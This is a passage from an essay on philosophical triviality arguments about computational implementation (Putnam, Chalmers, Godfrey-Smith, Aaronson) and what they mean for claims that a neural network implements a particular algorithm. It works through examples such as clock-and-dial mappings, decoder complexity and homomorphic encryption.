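Training gives a network something like a function, because it adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. But any series of steps that ends in the right answer improves the outputs, so the network as a whole has the same function whichever algorithm it follows. A mechanist would have to look for the functions of its parts by testing how later layers respond to the states in the middle. Researchers can do this experiment, and it would eliminate groupings of states that make no difference later in the network, but more than one grouping might survive. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* (2012), Shagrir argues that even the theories of implementation designed to stop universal implementation allow for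 systems that implement more than one thing at once.

### Labels chosen after the event

Copeland is dissatisfied with the result he proved and attributes it to the labels. As with Putnam's rock, we can add the label for the next step only after seeing what the wall has done. Copeland therefore excludes labelling schemes fixed after the event. Like several of Putnam's critics, he also requires the labels to describe correctly what the machine would have done in other circumstances.

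Anyone who studies an unfamiliar machine proposes labels after watching it, so a mapping can't be excluded only because it was made afterwards. But its labels must stay the same when the machine does something new. Researchers who study networks can check this by choosing a mapping on one set of inputs and testing it on another. A mapping put together case by case will fail the test because it has no labels for the new cases.

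Copeland's exclusion can still allow two rival mappings. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, but its middle layer only records them, like the sheet of paper with "3 × 12" on it. One rule fixed in advance could turn every such record into a running total, and another could turn it into partial products. We could not use the exclusion to determine which procedure the network follows, or to detect that it has not begun to multiply at this stage.

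### Letting the context choose the labels

Curtis-Trudel agrees with Searle that systems compute only relative to a way of regarding them, but denies that this makes computation trivial. Curtis-Trudel compares computing to counting. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that if someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks for the number, the question is unclear, because the pile is both 52 cards and one pack. Counting is still not trivial, because once we know that we are counting cards, 51 is wrong.

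Curtis-Trudel accordingly makes implementation a relation among three things: a system, a computational model, and a labelling scheme that groups the system's states and assigns a value to each group. Putnam's rock may run every automaton, but it needs a different scheme for each. Once we hold the scheme fixed, we can be mistaken about whether a circuit is an AND gate. Engineers build chips that settle at around 0 volts or at around 2 to 3 volts, so it makes sense to group the voltages that way. A scheme for the brain should fit what people do and what biologists know about the brain's structure. Several schemes may remain, and Curtis-Trudel is content to choose among them on grounds of convenience or mathematical elegance.

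People who disagree about the steps of a network often disagree about the scheme. With GPT-2 small, one researcher might group the activations by the order of the names and another by which name occurs twice. Curtis-Trudel would advise preferring the scheme that predicts correctly in more situations, especially new ones, much as a scientist chooses between two curves that pass through the same data. If one scheme does better, that settles the dispute, and if they do equally well, each researcher is right relative to their own scheme. This may satisfy someone who only wants a convenient description, but it is less useful to a safety assessor, because the two schemes may give different predictions in circumstances that nobody has tried. Curtis-Trudel does not claim to have made computation non-trivial in every setting, and accepts that scientists with different schemes will sometimes talk past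 each other.

### Accepting that the bucket computes

The philosopher Peter Schweizer sees no need to restrict what counts as implementation. He accepts the simple mapping account and grants that a bucket of water implements whatever program turns out to describe the human mind. To conclude that the bucket has a mind, we also need the premise that running the right program is sufficient for having one. Schweizer rejects this premise, whereas defenders of the computational theory of mind have usually kept it and tried to show that the bucket isn't really running the program.

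Schweizer thinks scientists should begin with what they want to explain. A theory of the mind is needed to explain how people hold conversations, but not to explain anything a bucket does. An explanation of a drinks machine needs a mapping that starts with real coins, ends with real cans, and follows the causal path between them. A computational theory of the brain should do the same, and it should predict both what a person will say next and which brain state will come next. Schweizer regards these as requirements for a useful explanation, but does not think they separate genuine implementations from false ones. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, groups him with Curtis-Trudel as appealing to an explanatory perspective, and remarks that such positions are apparently not realist enough for the philosopher Frances Egan.

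Schweizer complains that many computational accounts of the brain leave out the intermediate steps of the computation. For example, one brain system takes in signals about the velocity of the eyes and produces signals about their position. Scientists describe it as computing an integral, since integrating velocity gives position. That description identifies the function the system computes but not the algorithm it uses. Schweizer would call an account properly computational only if it specified a procedure and matched the procedure's steps to states of the brain.

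By this standard, anyone who says a network multiplies by successive addition must say which activations hold the running total, show that they lie on the path from input to output, and predict their values for new inputs. Many algorithm claims would fail, and Schweizer could reject them as bad explanations without calling them false. But he sees no reason to expect that only one mapping will meet the standard. If successive addition and partial products both meet it, he would say that no deeper fact determines which one the network implements, and that researchers may use whichever suits their purpose.

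## Chalmers's clock and dial and the demand for the right causal structure

Chalmers answered Putnam by requiring that the system would also have made the right transitions in circumstances that never arose. He then found that this counterfactual constraint rules out much less than it seems to. A rock with a watch embedded in it satisfies the constraint for every automaton that takes no input.

### The counterfactual constraint

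The constraint changes the simple mapping account in two ways. Every state of the automaton must correspond to some physical state, and every rule in the automaton's table must hold reliably for those physical states, whether or not the actual run uses it.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 but not published until 2012, Chalmers maintained that the demand for reliable transitions "does all the work" of keeping implementation from being trivial. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, reports that many philosophers at the time agreed.

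Others deny that transitions a system never makes can matter, at least for consciousness. Chalmers mentions a 1989 argument by Tim Maudlin. Suppose we block a connection in an idle part of the brain. What the brain would have done in some other circumstances has changed, but its actual activity has not, and Maudlin finds it implausible that the person's experience would change. Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, also argues from what an automaton actually does over a finite time. This objection has little force against algorithm claims, whatever its force for consciousness, because people make those claims partly to predict what a system will do with new inputs.

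### A clock and a dial

A clock, in Chalmers's sense, is a part of a system that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has as many states as we need and stays in whichever one somebody sets it to. Chalmers thinks most physical objects contain both. Radioactive decay might provide a clock, and marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Sprevak notes that we could easily add both by putting a wristwatch inside the object.

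Suppose an automaton has three states, where A leads to B, B leads to A, and C leads to A. If it starts in A, it alternates between A and B and never reaches C, so Putnam's method provides no physical state for C. Chalmers writes the system's state as a pair, [clock, dial], and uses a second dial setting for C.

| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | A | B |
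| 4 | B | A |
| 5 | A | B |

In the actual run the dial stands at 1, so the system goes down the middle column. To fill in the right-hand column, we put C at the top and follow the automaton's rules from there. Over these five ticks, the mapping is

A = [1,1] or [3,1] or [5,1] or [2,2] or [4,2]
B = [2,1] or [4,1] or [3,2] or [5,2]
C = [1,2]

Every rule now holds for every pair that has a successor in the table. If the dial had stood at 2 at the start, the system would have begun in C and gone on to A, as it should. If somebody turns the dial halfway through, the system moves to the other column and continues correctly. A cloud that would have spoiled Putnam's mapping doesn't affect this one, which ignores the rock's temperature and uses a clock that runs the same in the shade. If the automaton has more states that the run doesn't reach, we add dial settings. The pairs at the last tick still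 have no labelled successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states.

The construction also meets Copeland's requirement that labels not be fixed after the event, because anyone who knows the series of clock states can write out the whole table before the run begins.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has exactly one successor, so their transitions form a few chains of states that end in loops, and a clock with a dial has the same structure. He says that something that could only ever go through one series of states would be a wind-up toy, whereas a person would have acted differently if things in the world had gone differently.

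### Adding a record of the inputs

Once an automaton takes inputs, one state can have several successors, so a clock and a dial are no longer enough to implement it. In the lamp's table, off leads to on if someone presses the button and to off if nobody does. A clock goes from its first state to its second in either case, so the second state would have to count as both on and off.

Chalmers repairs the construction with an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible series of inputs. It might record each input by making a new mark. For the lamp, we can let records with an even number of presses stand for off and records with an odd number stand for on. One more press always moves the record to the other group, and a step without a press always leaves it in the same group. All four of the lamp's rules therefore hold, including any that the actual run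 doesn't use.

We can treat any other automaton in the same way. We work out which state each series of inputs would lead to and assign the record of that series to that state. If no series of inputs leads to a state, we use another dial setting for that state, as before.

The record provides only the inner states, and the system must still produce the right outputs. Chalmers therefore concludes that a system with a record of its inputs and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior as its own. If we attach a record and a dial to his machine that always outputs zero, it also implements the automaton that tests for primes before outputting zero. Likewise, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers calls the result about the prime tester counterintuitive, but thinks we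 must accept it for automata of this kind.

The record has no effect on what the machine does, and Chalmers considered adding a condition to exclude it on roughly those grounds. But he saw that the genuine prime tester also always outputs zero, so its calculations have no effect on its output either.

He also gives an argument that doesn't rely on a record. According to a theorem, any two automata that give the same outputs for the same inputs both implement some simpler automaton that also gives those outputs. The zero-outputter and the prime tester, for instance, both implement an automaton with a single state that always outputs zero. If a creature's mind depended only on the simplest automaton that accounts for its behaviour, two creatures that behaved alike would have the same mind, which is behaviourism again. Chalmers concludes that functionalists must either count structure beyond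 that simplest automaton as relevant or stop describing minds with automata of this sort.

The result matters for networks too, because a network that passes its whole input forward from layer to layer contains a record of this kind. If we could group the total states of a layer however we liked, we could find the intermediate states of any procedure that gives the network's outputs.

### States made of separate parts

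Each state of the automata so far has been a single label, such as A or "on". Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each with a limited number of values. Its rules determine each component's next value from the current values of all the components and any input. To implement it, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, with the region's conditions mapped to the component's values. The rules must hold for every combination of values.

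A three-digit binary counter is a small example. Its components are a fours digit, a twos digit and a ones digit, each 0 or 1. It adds one at every step, so it runs from 000 to 111 and then returns to 000. The ones digit changes at every step, the twos digit changes when the ones digit is 1, and the fours digit changes when both other digits are 1.

Three components with two values each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so a system must satisfy eight conditionals to implement the counter. For example, if the regions are at 0, 1 and 1, they must go to 1, 0 and 0. Each conditional allows only one of eight possible results. A system with random transitions would have a 1 in 8⁸ chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of satisfying all eight under a given labelling.

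Chalmers considers a larger automaton with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It imposes at least 10^1000 conditionals, and he puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states will satisfy them at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This estimate assumes that the labelling was not chosen to fit the system. Triviality arguments use labellings that are chosen to fit, so the estimate is less decisive against them than it looks. In principle, a clock and a dial can satisfy the conditionals of an inputless automaton with 10^1000 states as surely as those of one with three. In his 1996 paper, Chalmers credits the requirement that the parts of a state can vary independently with blocking trivial implementations.

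Trying to implement the counter with three clocks, one in each region, shows why this matters. We start the clocks together and label each clock's successive states with the successive values of its digit, so the regions go through 000, 001, 010 and so on. Suppose that when the regions stand for 001, somebody puts the ones clock back by one tick. The regions then stand for 000 and should go to 001. But the twos clock still moves on to its next state, which stands for 1, so the regions go to 011. The clocks don't implement the counter because its twos digit has to depend on its ones digit, and the twos clock runs independently of the ones clock. Chalmers makes the same point about a system with a separate input memory in each region.

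The requirement that the regions be separate is essential. Suppose a wheel has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and turns one position at every step. If we could define the components however we liked, we could say that the twos digit is 1 whenever the wheel is at 2, 3, 6 or 7, and define the other digits similarly. The wheel would then satisfy all eight conditionals without having any parts that correspond to the digits. Chalmers shows that, without some such condition, we could turn any implementation of an ordinary automaton into an implementation of the matching combinatorial one.

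The condition also excludes some real computers. A laptop with virtual memory stores values wherever there is free space, so a variable in a program has no fixed location. Chalmers suggests first describing the laptop as a more complicated automaton whose components have fixed locations, and then relating that automaton to the program mathematically. Networks raise a similar problem, because a quantity may be spread across many activations that also carry other quantities. Causal abstraction, the successor to this account in research on networks, therefore lets researchers re-describe the activations before dividing them into parts.

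### How much the parts exclude

Chalmers found that a contrived mapping could still succeed if every region recorded the whole previous state of all the regions, together with any input. Each region's state would then contain a record of everything that led up to it, so we could assign it whatever value the automaton's rules required, even if someone had mixed the regions' states along the way. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length.

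Chalmers thinks such a system is probably physically impossible, but its logical possibility still troubles him. He suggests that the definition needs a further clause, perhaps one requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, and leaves the details open. The appeal to size is also weaker for short algorithms. Researchers often describe a network's algorithm with only a few variables and steps, and after four steps the records in three regions would be only 81 times as long as at the start.

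Sprevak objects instead that a list of components leaves out much of what distinguishes one computational method from another. A Turing machine reads its tape one square at a time, so to get from the first square to square 15,000 it must pass over all the squares in between. In a combinatorial-state automaton, any component can depend directly on any other. We could write rules that imitate the movement along the tape, but they would be mixed with the program's own rules, and nothing in the automaton would separate the two. The automaton also treats the tape and the mechanism that reads it as components of the same kind, whereas computer scientists distinguish a machine's data from what controls it. A translation into Chalmers's format can therefore preserve a machine's outputs but lose part of its method.

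Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's account of structure, but complains that Chalmers pays too little attention to what exactly a system implements. Egan (2012) argues that the models scientists use to explain cognition typically don't satisfy Chalmers's definition, so the definition can't be the foundation of their work.

### Godfrey-Smith's bucket

In 2009, Godfrey-Smith presented an argument that requires neither an added record nor explosive growth. Schiller explains it in *The Swapping Constraint* using a machine that sells a Coke for 15 cents and accepts coins of 5 and 10 cents. The machine has three states, "empty", "5 cents" and "10 cents". If it receives 10 cents while in the "10 cents" state, it releases a Coke and 5 cents in change and returns to "empty".

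Now suppose people drop their coins into a bucket of water. Each coin leaves the water in a condition it has never been in before, and the ripples disturb the air above in a unique way. A designer who knew in enormous detail how the water would respond could build a device that detects these disturbances. Depending on the disturbance, the device would release a Coke, release a Coke with change, or do nothing.

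Two 5-cent coins leave the water in one condition and a single 10-cent coin leaves it in another, and we map both conditions to "10 cents". Series of up to three coins produce 15 conditions, including the initial one. Each condition results from only one series, so we never have to give it two labels. The mapping covers every series that might occur during the period, so it also satisfies the counterfactual constraint. The water serves as the input memory because every coin leaves a trace in it.

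According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith's argument against combinatorial-state automata has almost the same structure. We can divide the water into regions, and each region will also be in a new condition after every coin. We then sort each region's conditions into the values of one component, just as we sorted the conditions of the whole bucket.

Chalmers replied to Godfrey-Smith that his own requirement is stronger than this. Suppose that many conditions of the left half of the bucket count as 0 and many conditions of the right half count as 1. Each left-hand condition must lead to the correct result when combined with each right-hand one, even if the two come from different series of coins. The sorting doesn't label the results of such mixtures, and there is no reason to expect the water to behave correctly after them.

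Godfrey-Smith considered this demand too strong because systems such as brains age. To meet it, a brain would have to work properly with one part as it was in youth and the other parts as they are in old age. He thought a brain could surely implement an automaton without being able to do that. His objection has less force for a trained network, whose weights stay the same from one input to the next. Researchers can also test a network in mixed states by copying some of its activations on one input into its run on another.

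### Restricting which states may share a label

Godfrey-Smith concluded that a definition of implementation must limit which physical states may share a label. One option is to allow only natural groupings, whose members resemble one another physically. The states in which a lamp is on all produce light, but the states of the water that count as "10 cents" may have nothing in common except their place in the designer's scheme.

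It is hard to say how alike physical conditions must be to count as the same computational state. Sprevak points out that many ordinary computers group different electrical signals in different places into one state, so we can't ban every grouping of unlike conditions. A strict demand for physical resemblance would also conflict with the functionalist idea that very different materials can run the same program.

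Schiller proposes a test that doesn't require a general list of natural states. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disturbing the computation or adjusting the input and output devices. In a real vending machine, two slightly different states that both represent "10 cents" pass this test. Two such states of the bucket fail, because after a swap the next coin would produce ripples that the device has no instructions for. Schiller limits the test to states of a single system, since we couldn't swap a state of a silicon computer with a state of one made from tin cans and string.

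The swapping test rules out the bucket, but Chalmers's zero-outputter, with its record and dial, seems to pass it. Suppose two records stand for the same stage of the prime tester's calculation. If we swap them, the machine still outputs zero, no device needs adjusting, and the records that follow already have suitable labels. The test detects a contrived grouping when the outputs depend on it, but this machine outputs zero however its records are grouped.

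Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that no definition based on matching states with states can escape Putnam's theorem. He replaces such definitions with the idea of a system realising a function, which he develops from physical theories. This approach is attractive because the physical theory restricts the states from which we may build a mapping, and it does so independently of any algorithm. In the theory of electric circuits, for example, those states are described by voltages and currents.

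Scheutz later proposed a new formal definition of implementation in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001). It concerns bisimilar automata, which are, roughly, automata that can each match every move the other makes. A lamp that alternates between one off state and one on state is bisimilar to a lamp that cycles through two off states and two on states, because both respond to the button in the same way. The new definition can't distinguish bisimilar systems that have the same structure from those that don't. Scheutz concludes that a system's causal complexity and its computational complexity can differ. This is a problem for algorithm claims, because on the usual definition the zero-outputter and the prime tester are also bisimilar.

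Egan allows that contrived implementations are possible in principle. She denies that they make computational explanations trivial, because such an explanation also depends on how a creature uses the computation to exercise some ability. This is a reason to ignore the bucket in practice, but it doesn't settle which of two useful groupings is correct.

Read strictly, Chalmers's requirement of separate parts excludes rocks, buckets and sets of clocks, but it leaves open how to group the conditions of each part, even when none of the groupings is contrived. The device with low, middle and high voltages, which computes AND if only high counts as 1 and OR if middle and high both do, has separate wires for its inputs and its output. Under either grouping, it gives the right output for every combination of input voltages, tried or untried. Each group consists of neighbouring voltages, so appealing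 to natural states wouldn't favour either grouping. Chalmers doesn't mind a system implementing several computations at once, and gives the example of his own computer running a text editor and a clock program. But those are different programs that can run side by side, whereas AND and OR are rival descriptions of what the same three wires do.

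## The waterfall that plays chess and the work done by the decoder

Anyone using a rock or a bucket to help with a calculation would have to translate the question into a physical state and then translate a later physical state into an answer. Chalmers's requirements and Schiller's swapping test restrict the system's transitions and the grouping of its states, but they don't limit how much calculation the translation may involve. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that considering this amount of calculation is perhaps the easiest way to defeat the triviality argument. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size.

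His example is a waterfall, which Searle had listed with thermostats and pocket calculators as things that behave intelligently under some description. Suppose the water can start in any of *n* states, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and that each leads to its own final state, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. For any rule σ that rearranges the numbers 1 to *n*, we can label each starting state *s*ᵢ with *i* and its final state *t*ᵢ with σ(*i*). Under these labels, the waterfall always turns *i* into σ(*i*). For example, if there are three states and σ takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, we label the final states 3, 1 and 2. The numbers can stand for anything, so σ might represent a program for playing chess. These labels cover every starting state, whereas Putnam's covered only a single run.

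Aaronson argues that to choose a move with the waterfall, we would have to convert the board position into a starting state, let the water fall, and read a good move off the final state. But the labels on the final states already contain the good moves, so whoever wrote them had to work out the moves first. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that uses similar amounts of time and memory. He doesn't prove this, and a proof would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. If he is right, the waterfall is irrelevant to chess regardless of who observes it.

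We can turn the argument into a test by comparing the work of encoding the input and decoding the output with the work of getting the answer from the same input by the best method that doesn't use the system. If encoding and decoding together take at least as much work, we could have run the decoder on the raw input, and the system has contributed nothing. A chess computer passes because typing in a position and reading off a move take hardly any work.

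Some contrived mappings that met other requirements fail this one. We had to follow the automaton's rules ourselves to fill in the table for Chalmers's clock and dial. We also have to run the prime tester on the zero-outputter's record of its inputs to match that record to a stage of the calculation.

Aaronson anticipates the objection that he assumes his conclusion when he assumes a reasonable encoding. Factoring a large number is hard, for instance, but it would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors. He replies that every computational problem includes a convention for writing its inputs and outputs. If we had to solve chess problems just to write down the states of the water, simulating the waterfall would no longer be purely a problem about waterfalls.

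### Translators weaker than the problem

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a method for solving one problem with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about another problem. They call a problem NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions reduces to it. These reductions must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length.

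Complexity theorists also wanted to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under polynomial-time reductions, all of these problems would qualify, because the translator has enough time to ignore the oracle and solve the problem itself. They therefore used weaker translators. One common definition limits the translator's working memory to an amount that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, which is on the order of 20 bits for an input of a million bits. When Aaronson wrote, nobody had proved that such a translator is weaker than one with polynomial time, though complexity theorists strongly believed it. He concludes that a claimed equivalence between playing chess and simulating a waterfall is empty unless somebody can show it using translators too weak to solve those problems themselves.

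Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, include a limit of this kind in their definition of one machine simulating another. To explain why they need it, they describe a machine that leaves its starting data unchanged and writes one more 1 on its tape at every step. The decoder reads the data, counts the 1s, and runs a universal computer, which can run any program, on that data for that many steps. After 50 steps, the decoder therefore reports exactly the state the universal computer would have reached after 50 steps. The match holds for every starting state and every number of steps, so a counterfactual requirement alone doesn't exclude this example, even though the machine only stores the data and keeps count of the steps.

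Cotler and Rezchikov summarise the problem in a schematic inequality:

max{complexity of the simulator, complexity of the decoder} ≥ complexity of the simulated machine

The inequality constrains the simulator only if the decoder is less complex than the simulated machine, in which case the simulator must be at least as complex as that machine. Otherwise, the inequality holds however simple the simulator is. The definition limits the decoder's running time based on the length of the state it reports. The counting machine's decoder exceeds any such limit, because the universal computer may stay in one short state forever while the row of 1s keeps growing, and the decoder's work grows with the row.

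They also consider decoders that tolerate small errors in the physical state. They prove that, with these decoders, a universal computer cannot be simulated by systems that preserve volume as they move, which include some of the most predictable in physics, or by a standard class of chaotic systems. This proves that some physical systems fail to implement a computation under a precise definition, though it doesn't answer Putnam directly, because his automata are finite.

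In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) defines what it means for a program to implement an algorithm, but leaves for a later paper the question of what resources are needed to represent the algorithm's data. Geiger and colleagues accept that, if nothing restricts the translation, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions.

### Counting the operations

Suppose three systems each receive two 100-digit numbers, and a decoder has to output the product. The school method is to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 multiplications and produces 100 rows of digits. Adding up the rows takes roughly 10,000 additions. The table counts these single-digit operations and ignores carrying and copying.

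| What the system does | Work in the system | Work left for the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the two numbers | none | 10,000 multiplications and about 10,000 additions |
| Produces the 100 rows | 10,000 multiplications | about 10,000 additions |
| Produces the product | 10,000 multiplications and about 10,000 additions | none |

The first system is a scaled-up version of the sheet of paper with "3 × 12" on it. Its decoder does all the work that we would have to do without the system, so the system saves us nothing. The second system saves about half the work and the third saves all of it, so the test can give intermediate results as well as a yes or no.

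The results depend on the method we use for comparison. Aaronson mentions faster ways to multiply, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. For long enough numbers, someone using such a method would finish sooner by ignoring the second system's rows and computing the answer from the input. A claim that a system saves work is therefore provisional unless we know the fastest method that doesn't use it, and complexity theorists can seldom prove that a method is the fastest.

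A claim that a network implements an algorithm is also a claim about the intermediate steps, so we should apply the test to each of the algorithm's variables. Suppose a network multiplies 37 by 12, and someone claims it does so by repeated addition, with running totals of 12, 24 and so on up to 432 and 444. If an early layer stores only the two inputs, a decoder can still output 432, but the layer fails the test because the decoder has to calculate 36 × 12 itself.

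A layer can also pass the test for the wrong reason. Suppose the network used partial products, adding 370 and 74 to get 444. A decoder can get 432 by subtracting 12 from 444, which takes much less computation than working it out from the inputs. The network has saved the decoder some work, even though it never held 432 as a running total. So the test can show that a network has done some of the work, but rival accounts of how it did the work may both pass. The test also can't settle whether the AND/OR device computes AND or OR, since swapping the labels 0 and 1 takes the same work whichever labelling we start with.

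### Growing problems and finite networks

Complexity theorists usually describe how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, partly because the exact number depends on details such as how many tapes a machine has, whereas the difference between polynomial and exponential growth hardly ever does. But a trained network has a fixed number of weights. If it multiplies two-digit numbers, there are only 10,000 possible questions, and a table of 10,000 entries answers each of them in one step, so we learn nothing about this case from the school method's rate of growth.

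We could count actual operations instead, but the count depends on what we treat as one operation. On a processor with a built-in multiplication instruction, the decoder for the sheet of paper needs only one step. The problem is worse for a single run, because we can read 12, 24 and 36 into three successive states of a sealed box with a list of only three labels, which leaves hardly any decoding work to measure.

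Cotler and Rezchikov point out that every physical computer is in effect a finite-state machine, but that we don't model it as one when we want to understand its computations. We treat a laptop as though its memory could grow, because its program would work the same way if it did. Researchers could similarly treat a network as one member of a family that handles longer and longer numbers. They would need evidence for this, such as correct answers on numbers longer than any in training. If a network multiplies three-digit numbers but fails on four-digit ones, it is unclear which family it belongs to.

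### Fast tables and short programs

A decoder can be measured by the length of its description as well as by the time it takes, and a fast decoder can have a very long description. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers, from 000 to 999, has a million entries. Finding one takes very little time because the six digits of the two numbers give its position in the table. A multiplication program needs only a few lines and also works for longer numbers, whereas a table for 100-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries.

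The counting machine has the opposite sort of decoder. "Run the universal computer for as many steps as there are 1s" is a short instruction that can take any amount of time to carry out. The decoder that multiplies the numbers on a sheet of paper is short too. A limit on length would therefore exclude mappings assembled case by case, such as the one for Godfrey-Smith's bucket, but would allow decoders that do the whole calculation. A limit on time would exclude long calculations but allow tables.

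The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, this length depends on the description language, but in some universal languages the shortest description is longer than in any other language by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object. For a small object, that fixed amount may be larger than the difference we want to measure. *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings* notes that this makes the measure hard to use in concrete cases, and recommends restricting the computers on which the programs run.

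Invented words can also hide complexity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, which shortens a complicated statement about emeralds to "all emeralds are grue". *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) deals with this by also counting the length of the definitions. We can likewise give a contrived grouping of a bucket's states a one-letter name, but we then have to count the long list that defines the letter.

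*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* uses Kolmogorov complexity to choose between rival interpretations of a system. An interpretation must map the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, map the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, and get the counterfactuals right. Among interpretations that meet these requirements, the criterion favours the one with the shortest description. This works well for the counting machine, since "it counts" is a shorter interpretation than one that includes a universal computer. But if we ranked every automaton this way, the single-state automaton would win, because it fits every system under the simplest possible mapping. We therefore have to weigh the length of the mapping against how much of the system's behaviour the algorithm accounts for. Laptops with virtual memory are also awkward for the criterion, because a faithful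 mapping has to track where each variable is.

Other proposals look at the length of the system's description. Aaronson reports that some of Searle's critics held that a computer could in principle converse using a giant table listing a reply to every possible conversation so far. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits, the table is finite, though far too big to fit in the observable universe. On their argument, a compact program with the same behaviour would be different, because we could explain how it works in so little space only by supposing that it represents concepts and reasons with them. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but is reluctant to conclude that compactness makes a program conscious.

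The argument is more secure when we apply it to algorithms. There are 10¹⁰ pairs of five-digit numbers, counting from 00000, and a table of their products would contain about 10¹¹ digits. A network with a million weights that multiplies nearly all of these pairs correctly cannot be storing that table, so it must use some regularity in multiplication. This is good evidence that it has some algorithm, but not evidence for any particular one, since repeated addition and partial products are both short.

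*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity to answer Putnam. It counts a system's outputs only if they are independent, meaning that knowing one output doesn't greatly shorten the description of another. Each state of a wall largely determines the next, and relabelling the states cannot make them independent, so the wall scores about zero. But the condition less clearly excludes a system that merely records what people put into it. A sheet of paper on which people write unrelated pairs of numbers seems to meet the condition, since its states are as independent as the inputs.

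### Computing on encrypted numbers

A decoder may be easy for one person to run and infeasible for another. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009, lets us calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A toy version, much too small to be secure, uses the secret key 101. To encrypt a 1, we add a multiple of 101 to a small odd number. To encrypt a 0, we add a multiple of 101 to a small even number. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd or even.

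Suppose the key is 101, and we encrypt two 1s as 7 + 707 = 714 and 5 + 404 = 409. A machine that doesn't have the key multiplies them and gets 292,026. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product is an encrypted 1, the correct result for 1 AND 1. If the first bit had been a 0, encrypted as 6 + 707 = 713, the product would have been 291,617, which leaves a remainder of 30. This is even, so the result is an encrypted 0. Adding 1 to an encrypted bit flips it, which gives NOT. *Build A Computer Out Of Polynomials* (Mui, 2025) describes a scheme that performs these operations with polynomials instead of whole numbers, and notes that AND and NOT are enough to build any computation. The remainders grow with each multiplication, and decryption becomes unreliable once they exceed the key, so practical schemes have to control this growth.

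*Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) calls a scheme compact if the work needed to decrypt doesn't depend on the function computed. Someone with the key then does no more work after a million encrypted steps than after one, so by Aaronson's test the machine has done the computation. If the scheme is secure, someone without the key would need exponential time to read the result. The machine doesn't help that person, who would do better to calculate the answer directly.

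We therefore have to decide whether somebody must have a decoder that needs little computation, or whether such a decoder need only exist. Aaronson's talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* includes a thought experiment by Andy Drucker, in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of a brain and the only key is in another galaxy. The blogger jessicata (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that if the simulation is conscious with the key beside it, moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference, and neither should moving it a light year away or destroying it. The argument seems at least as good for algorithms as for consciousness, because destroying a distant key doesn't change how the machine operates.

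Vanessa Kosoy takes the opposite view in a comment on Aaronson's post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. Kosoy argues that a program is running only if the physical events would have been different had its outputs been different, judged by what a particular agent knows about physics and mathematics. To an agent without the key, the machine's states look random whatever the program does, so the program doesn't count as running. This is a reasonable account of when an algorithm claim is useful to someone, but as an account of what the machine does, it has the odd consequence that the machine could start running a program when somebody learns the key.

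If we count decoders that nobody has, however, we need a limit on their length. For any million-bit record and any run of an algorithm that we can write in a million bits, a million-bit key listing the places where they differ turns one into the other. This is Putnam's construction again, with the key as the contrived mapping. If we allow only 256-bit keys, and each key pairs records with runs one to one, the chance that any of the 2²⁵⁶ keys turns a random record into one particular run is at most 2²⁵⁶ divided by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A short key that works is therefore overwhelming evidence that the record is not random. Adele Lopez, commenting on jessicata's post, similarly relies on the Kolmogorov complexity of the mapping to exclude contrived cases. The calculation doesn't cover a decoder that ignores the record and generates the run itself, so we still need the limit on the decoder's work.

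A short, fast decoder can exist even if researchers can't find it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, cite homomorphic encryption as proof that a system can compute systematically without any easily readable representation of the quantities it uses. They note that such encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, which may hint at why trained networks tend towards simpler formats. Even in simple formats, some quantities are much easier to overlook than others. They describe a small network that learned to compute two features of its input perfectly, one easy and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the hard one for only about 5%. The network's last step read both features off that layer in the same simple way, but a standard analysis of the main directions of variation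 clearly revealed only the easy one.

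## Probes that read answers out of untrained networks

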